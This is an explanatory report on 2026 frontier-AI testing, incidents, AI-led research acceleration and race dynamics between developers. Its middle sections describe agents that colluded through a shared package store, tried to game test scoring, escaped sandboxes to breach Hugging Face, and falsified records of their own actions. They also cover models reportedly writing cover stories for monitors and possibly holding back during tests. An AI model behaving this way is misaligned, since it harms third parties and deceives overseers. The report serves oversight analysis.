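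Outside testers also disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved. Sequitur Research found large gains in biology over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, but the results may also differ because the tests did. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

### How many runs would reveal a rare fault?

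Even a model that behaves naturally during tests can have faults too rare for a short test to reveal. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs to bring this down to 0.05, which requires

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*),

or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs to find.

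Suppose each run lasts 16 hours, close to the median on Zero Energy, and the tester can run 1,000 agents in parallel. The tester would need 30 batches, or 480 hours (20 days). The table extends the calculation to other faults and to a smaller tester, and assumes each run costs $168, the figure from Zero Energy.

| How often the fault occurs | Runs needed | Time with 1,000 agents | Time with 100 agents | Cost |
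|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 16 hours | 2 days | $50,000 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days | 20 days | $500,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 | 20 days | 200 days | $5 million |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 299,572 | 200 days | 5.5 years | $50 million |

A usage cap makes the problem much worse. A tester who had SecureBio's 18 days but could run only ten agents at a time could complete 270 such runs, enough to be reasonably sure of seeing faults that occur in at least one run in 90. Rarer faults still matter once a model is in wide use. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, a fault that occurred once in 10,000 tasks would occur 100 times a day.

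The calculation assumes testers recognise the fault whenever it appears. If they missed half the cases, they would need twice as many runs. If the model could detect when it was being tested and misbehaved only at other times, no number of runs would be enough.

In another respect, though, the calculation is too pessimistic, because testers can put a model in situations where they expect trouble, as SecureBio did, instead of giving it random tasks. The fault SecureBio found affected about 98% of requests, so a handful of attempts would have revealed it. Short tests are good at finding common faults where somebody thought to look, but they often miss faults that are rare or that nobody anticipated.

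### What companies promise

Many companies have written rules about testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers. Nine specified when or how often the company would evaluate its models, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Neither commitment guarantees outside testers any particular amount of time.

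The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, grades companies on their wider safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, for which seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on what the companies had published, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed.

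Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta came fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, and none of the three had answered the survey. Every company did worst on existential safety, which concerns keeping AI under human control. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

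Several of the reviewers share the institute's fears about AI, so a more optimistic panel might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The method also favours companies that publish a lot. The grades are decent evidence about companies' transparency and promises, but they don't show how long anyone tested a particular model.

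### The US government begins testing

In May 2026 the US government announced that it would examine leading models before release, a sharp change for an administration that had favoured leaving AI companies alone. About a month earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in widely used software without human help.

A group called TRAINS does the testing, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The group draws on several departments as well as intelligence and health agencies, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversees it. TRAINS looks for dangers involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The arrangement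 was voluntary, and TRAINS had not disclosed which tests it would use.

The government soon went further with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Three days later, a directive barred people who weren't US citizens from using the model, reportedly because Amazon had found a way to make it search for security flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then worked with officials on a system to block such tricks, and restored access on 1 July.

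Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Even so, this kind of case supports the testers' complaint, because a serious concern about safeguards emerged within three days of release. Longer testing might have caught the weakness before release, though far more people try to break a released model than work on any testing team.

In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before releasing it widely. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the normal procedure, and both companies asked for a consistent process they could plan around. Government testers can probably ask for more time than a non-profit that depends on a company's goodwill. But if the process has no fixed length, officials could rush it or use it to punish a company they dislike.

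### Can automation and staged access make up the time?

Testing doesn't have to take as long as it did in 2023. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that automated tests were one reason it needed less time. The sampling calculation supports this up to a point, because a company with 10,000 agents could finish the 20-day search in two days. OpenAI could presumably spare enough of the chips it used to train Astra for this. It has also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the work its own staff do with Codex, its programming agent. These simulations should be harder for a model to recognise as tests than artificial puzzles are.

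Automation helps outside testers less, because they can't run more agents than the company allows. People also still have to invent new tests and judge ambiguous results.

Companies can also widen access gradually. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. It restricts Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, to vetted customers. OpenAI limits its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Staged access lets people learn from real use while fewer of them can do harm. Companies also sometimes hold a model back for months before releasing it to anyone.

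But neither precaution protects against a model that does damage inside the company. Some evaluators, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore want outsiders to start testing during training. That would also give the testers more time without delaying the release.

The complaint that models are released faster than they can be tested is strongest for outside testers looking for rare faults in long tasks. Some of them have only days to test, limited access to the model, and tests that the best models already pass. The complaint is weaker for developers' own testing, where automation can save a lot of time and outsiders can't see how many hours or runs the company devoted to each danger.

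### Figures that would settle it

SecureBio published its dates 15 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. The AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results a day earlier, when GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on release day, but customers could use the model before they could read the full outside reports.

To judge whether testing keeps pace, outsiders would need the following for every frontier model:

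- the date when training ended and the date when staff began using the model;
- the dates when each outside tester gained and lost access, and the number of runs they could afford;
- whether they tested the version that the company released, with and without its safeguards;
- what they found, and what the company changed as a result;
- every serious fault discovered after release, with an assessment of whether a longer test would have revealed it.

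The last item matters most, because it would show whether testers needed more time or better tests. Companies already have much of this information, and an embedded evaluator could check it without publishing the technical details.

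## Have developers lost control of their systems?

The most serious known failures of 2026 happened while companies were testing and training models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

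### What the agents did

The test was called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments with no direct access to the internet. They could install software from an internal package store, which they all shared.

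OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on 8 July. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw the agent had to use could not be exploited. Agents with those tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another in the package store.

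METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed OpenAI would check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully and stopped there. Instead, they spent days trying to fool or tamper with the scoring, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

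Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR, which later read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, although at least one judged it malicious and refused. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

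The agents got in with login details that people had left exposed on the internet, and through weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

### Who noticed, and when

The break-in followed two months of smaller incidents.

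| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left notes for one another during training, then reached the internet | One team noticed, but the problem continued |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package store during a hacking test | Staff traced an alert to the test and decided not to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline, found the intrusion and closed the known gaps |
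| 8–9 July | Set up new message boards and reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day, according to the timeline on Dubach's personal site. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

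The warnings that OpenAI missed are more worrying than the week's delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several cases in which the company had failed to act. Its engineers made repairs on 5 and 6 July and hacking tests resumed on the 7th, but agents were exchanging messages again on the 8th. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents had not realised that agents were communicating at all. The company had also trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, which may have taught the model that such tricks work.

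Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover the incidents in training or OpenAI's response. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though METR says it disclosed any important removals in the report.

### A bad test or a badly behaved model?

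Suppose engineers build a practice target for a hacking test but accidentally leave it connected to the internet, and the model mistakes a real company for part of the exercise and attacks it. The model has followed its instructions, and the engineers need to build a better test. If the model instead gets round a barrier, or identifies a target as out of bounds and attacks it anyway, a better test may prevent the damage but won't correct the behaviour.

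The Hugging Face case involved both kinds of fault. OpenAI asked for hacking, removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks and gave supposedly isolated agents a shared store. But it did not ask anyone to attack an outside company, and the agents' reasoning shows that many of them knew this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive also saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. That is reassuring about the motive, but a system that will break into a company merely to pass a test is dangerous even without malice.

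Anthropic's cases look more like the result of bad tests, at least as the company describes them. It disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer blaming the set-up, and outsiders would need the logs to judge its explanation. Meta has since reported similar hacking by its agents (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

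The frequency of such behaviour is hard to estimate. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at most 16% of the runs included one. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, or it could be higher if models behave better when they suspect a test.

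### How much AI research does AI do?

People could also lose control more gradually, through recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely by itself.

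Claude also did the grading. According to a *Wall Street Journal* description relayed in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026), one Claude agent picked out about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents, another looked into how each had been done, and a third rated the AI's contribution. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, the 26% is too high, though the same bias would not easily explain such a steep rise in six months. A quarter of the tasks may also not be a quarter of the important work, since choosing which model to build next may matter more than a thousand routine experiments.

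At any moment in August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, which implies more than 21,000 blocks across the month's more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed around 50 of them to people. People still set the direction, but machines do nearly all the checking. The figures don't include bad actions that both systems missed.

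The agents also depend heavily on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This fairly strongly suggests that people still direct the work, but the waiting also gives the company a commercial reason to have people direct less of it.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028.

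### Has AI already doubled the pace?

Until the autumn, outside evidence supported a fairly calm view. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed incapable of research in key areas. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not yet reached its warning line, the point at which AI helps the company make two years of progress in one.

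METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is much less comforting. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider estimate, which allows for more than statistical error, as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

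One simple way to divide the increase is to credit AI with 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is less than a doubling, but a doubling is within the range of uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that the line "has already been crossed". Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" that line.

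Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That sounds incompatible with a mere doubling of pace, but it need not be. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

With *s* = 12, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires *f* to be only about 0.52. The other half of the work, which AI does not speed up, limits the overall gain. If AI could help as much with 90% of the work, the overall speed-up would be 5.7. The staff may also have overestimated, since their figure came from informal polls and interviews.

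The weakest part of METR's case is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The result also depends on three unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

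The pace of development could also double without starting a self-sustaining loop. If each generation of models used to take 120 days, a single speed-up of 1.9 times would cut that to 63 days for every later generation. If the speed-up kept compounding at the same rate, the next generations would take 63 days, then 33, then 17, and people would soon have no time to examine one model before it was building the next. One year of faster progress fits either pattern. METR found that AI's contribution was growing and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, which makes compounding more likely, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra calls her projection of superintelligence within a year a naive extrapolation that depends on the acceleration compounding.

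The earlier finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling is therefore out of date, or close to it, for Anthropic. But METR also found that people still controlled the company's research in October, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. It saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

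### Warnings from employees

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He said that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers had left with similar warnings before. This time, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

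Others were less certain. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. His colleague Daniel Selsam complained more specifically that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate models that recognise when they are being tested. Wright quotes him as saying, "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not."

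The November warnings came from many more people, but nearly all of them were anonymous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would choose profits over safety.

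An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic's reply undermines a compromise under discussion, in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and sell only products based on them. OpenAI's research model was internal and still reached Hugging Face.

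These employees know things the public doesn't, and many have money at stake in the companies they are criticising, so they are unlikely to be exaggerating for gain. But worried employees are more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones, and Mills gives no test results or model names that anyone could check. The claims about hidden reasoning are the easiest to believe, because METR found agents falsifying records in July. The claim that some models may be impossible to control is much harder to assess without knowing which controls the companies tried. Representative Greg Casar wants the employees to speak publicly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Their testimony would help if the companies let them discuss specific tests.

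### Early signs, or lessons learned?

Coxon and Selsam see the events of 2026 as early signs of something worse. They think the agents behaved as one should expect when companies reward persistence and results, and that more capable agents will do more damage and hide it better. Amodei also treats the Hugging Face break-in as an early sign and uses it to argue for pacing.

OpenAI describes the same break-in as a failure that it investigated, learned from and is now fixing. It says that the models ran with reduced safeguards, that the main model was never meant for release, and that the incident did not affect customers' data. It says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI has since tightened network restrictions, expanded the monitoring of models' reasoning and centralised its response to incidents.

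Hugging Face found the intrusion first and cut it off, and OpenAI discovered its own part a week later, so "found" and "contained" are generous words for what happened. It is less clear whether OpenAI has learned enough. Its July repairs failed within two days, and Press Trust of India reported that it paused some work again in September after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. But OpenAI dated that incident to 20 September and had announced the pause by the 25th, a much faster response than in the summer. The evidence so far is consistent with OpenAI getting better at catching misbehaviour but not eliminating it.

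Some later observations would help to decide between the two readings:

| What to watch | Would favour "early signs" | Would favour "found and fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovers an incident | Victims or outsiders, after days or weeks | The developer, within minutes or hours |
| Repeated faults | Agents find new ways round each repair | The same kind of incident stops |
| Where it happens | In ordinary use, with all safeguards on | Only in tests with safeguards off |
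| Concealment | More hidden reasoning and falsified records | Stated reasons keep matching actions |
| Cause | Independent investigators trace it to aims the model learned in training | They trace it to faulty tasks and settings |
| AI-led research | Pace keeps rising while people review less of the work | Pace levels off, or people keep up with it |

A fall in reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the repairs had worked or that models had become better at hiding what they do.

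## Can competing companies hold back?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their agents got into other organisations' systems. Each did so while its rivals carried on. Researchers had modelled the pressure against such pauses more than a decade earlier, in a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

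A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε*/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The gain and the loss balance when

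*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*). It rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as *μ* grows, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Knowledge makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If every team knows every capability, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader's safety level is above Δ/*e*, the runner-up does better by dropping its own precautions and overtaking, so the leader can't afford to be more careful than that. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

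| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams don't always add risk. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, five teams that know only their own capability face a risk of 4.0%, compared with 4.7% for two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

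Frontier companies are closest to the last column, since public tests show roughly who is ahead and by how much. But the race model assumes one race with one winner, while these companies release models every few weeks and share a market, so one that falls behind in one round can recover in the next. The race model also leaves out any way for teams to make promises and prove they have kept them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams who trusted one another more might agree to take more care than they would alone.

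### Two companies, one decision

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows when such an agreement would hold. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. Each makes a profit of 5 if both make the same choice. If only one races, it makes 8 and the other makes 2. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does and 2% if neither does. *L* is the loss a company assigns to a catastrophe.

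| | Payoff | *L* = 20 | *L* = 33 | *L* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race (each) | 5 − 0.2*L* | 1.0 | −1.6 | −5.0 |
| Both hold back (each) | 5 − 0.02*L* | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| One races (the racer) | 8 − 0.12*L* | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| One races (the other) | 2 − 0.12*L* | −0.4 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

A company gains 3 by racing, whether or not its rival races. If the rival races, racing adds 0.08*L* to the company's expected loss, so the company races if *L* is below 37.5. If the rival holds back, racing adds 0.1*L*, so the company races if *L* is below 30.

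Below 30, then, each company races regardless of what it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. Above 37.5, both hold back. Between 30 and 37.5, each company does whatever it expects the other to do, so reassurance alone could stop the race.

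A catastrophe could harm the world far more than it harms the company responsible, which can't lose more than it owns, so *L* may be small even when the danger is great. Stricter liability would raise *L*. A government could also fine companies for racing, and in this example any fine above 3 would make holding back the better choice at every value of *L*.

Companies face the decision again with each new model, which makes it easier to hold back if they can see what their rivals are doing. At *L* = 20, a company that breaks a truce gains 1 in that round. If its rival then races forever, it loses 3.6 in every later round. Leaving aside the chance that a catastrophe ends the game, keeping the truce is the better choice if the company values each round at least 22% as much as the one before. If cheating takes four rounds to notice, that threshold rises to 68%.

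### The pauses of 2026

The companies announced or acknowledged most of the year's pauses themselves. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that the company had shelved it.

| Company and dates | Cause | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
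| Anthropic, February to June | Fear of misuse of Mythos | General release, about four months | Use by selected partners | Anthropic; outsiders could see the restriction from April |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Some training of models meant for release, two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Models reached outside systems during tests | Some hacking tests and riskier training, several weeks | Less risky training | Anthropic |
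| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Some training and internal use of frontier models, 11 days | Product releases | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Its release, planned for October | Releases of other models | *Wall Street Journal* report |
| Anthropic, November to January | Security of the model's weights; alignment | Pretraining of the next model, at least six weeks | Product releases | Anthropic, in a prospectus and an essay |

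The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that burden is permanent, because the expanded monitoring uses, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A rival that monitors less can use that computing for research.

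In September, OpenAI used an 11-day pause in training to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. So even a short pause can be useful if a company knows what to look for.

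Rivals kept releasing models when a company paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, while GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased. Pretraining of Anthropic's next model was due to begin in November. That month, Google released three models, Alibaba released one, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit a pause, since developers must have begun work on them long before.

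The companies that paused training also kept selling models. OpenAI released three cheaper models during its 11-day pause, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it put off pretraining. A training pause costs a company little at first, because customers buy models it has already trained, but the loss comes months later, when the next model is late.

The Mythos delay may have been the biggest sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software blog, quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June the company was still limiting Mythos to partners such as banks and big technology companies, though it had just added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The six-week delay could also be a large sacrifice, since it would use up nearly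 half of a three-month lead.

This record contradicts the claim that no company can hold back alone, but it is also what one would expect from companies that race most of the time. Nearly all the pauses followed a company's own accident or a worrying test, which probably raised its estimate of *L*, and most ended once the company made repairs. No pause required a company to stay stopped for a year while others overtook it.

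### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, according to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would pause only if it was leading the field and there was a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that a pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer while less careful developers continued.

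Kaplan's reasoning fits the payoff example at any *L* below 37.5, where a company that expects its rivals to race does better by racing too. The new condition also resembles the 2013 model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. This is a serious weakness in a safety policy, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause when the race is close, which may be when a pause is most needed.

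Kaplan may still be right about what a lone pause would achieve. If a careless company is a month behind, stopping for a year mostly changes who arrives first. But a promise can also influence rivals. Amodei argues that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff. If so, they may also copy its exceptions. By July, outside reviewers had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar promises, though nobody has shown that they were following Anthropic.

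Anthropic dropped the promise but still delayed its next model in November. In a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley suspects that the company felt able to delay. He points out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and believes that Chinese developers were falling behind because it had become harder for them to train on the outputs of American models. He is guessing at Anthropic's motives, but his account fits a company that holds back when it expects its rivals to be slow too.

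### What may rivals agree on?

Companies that want to slow down together have to consider competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing their harms and benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to release a new model before March, a court might well treat that as a limit on output. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their losses.

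An agreement between competitors to hold back may be illegal even if its motive is good. A professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

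The law still leaves rivals a good deal of freedom. Any company can pause on its own and say so publicly. Companies can lobby Congress together for a mandatory slowdown. They can share safety research and write common technical standards, and a 1993 statute reduces the legal risk of joint research. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan. If Congress or a regulator imposed a limit, the companies wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves.

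Altman's view that companies can begin without an antitrust exemption is therefore compatible with Amodei's wish for government support. Common tests and outside evaluators are probably lawful. The measures that would do most to slow the race, such as a shared cap on computing power or an agreed release calendar, are much riskier legally. In the payoff example, a company with an *L* between 30 and 37.5 needs only good evidence that its rival is holding back, which a public pause might provide. Below 30, that evidence isn't enough, and a one-off restraint would need penalties that rivals can't easily impose on each other.

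### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did, but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, which Anthropic says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals.

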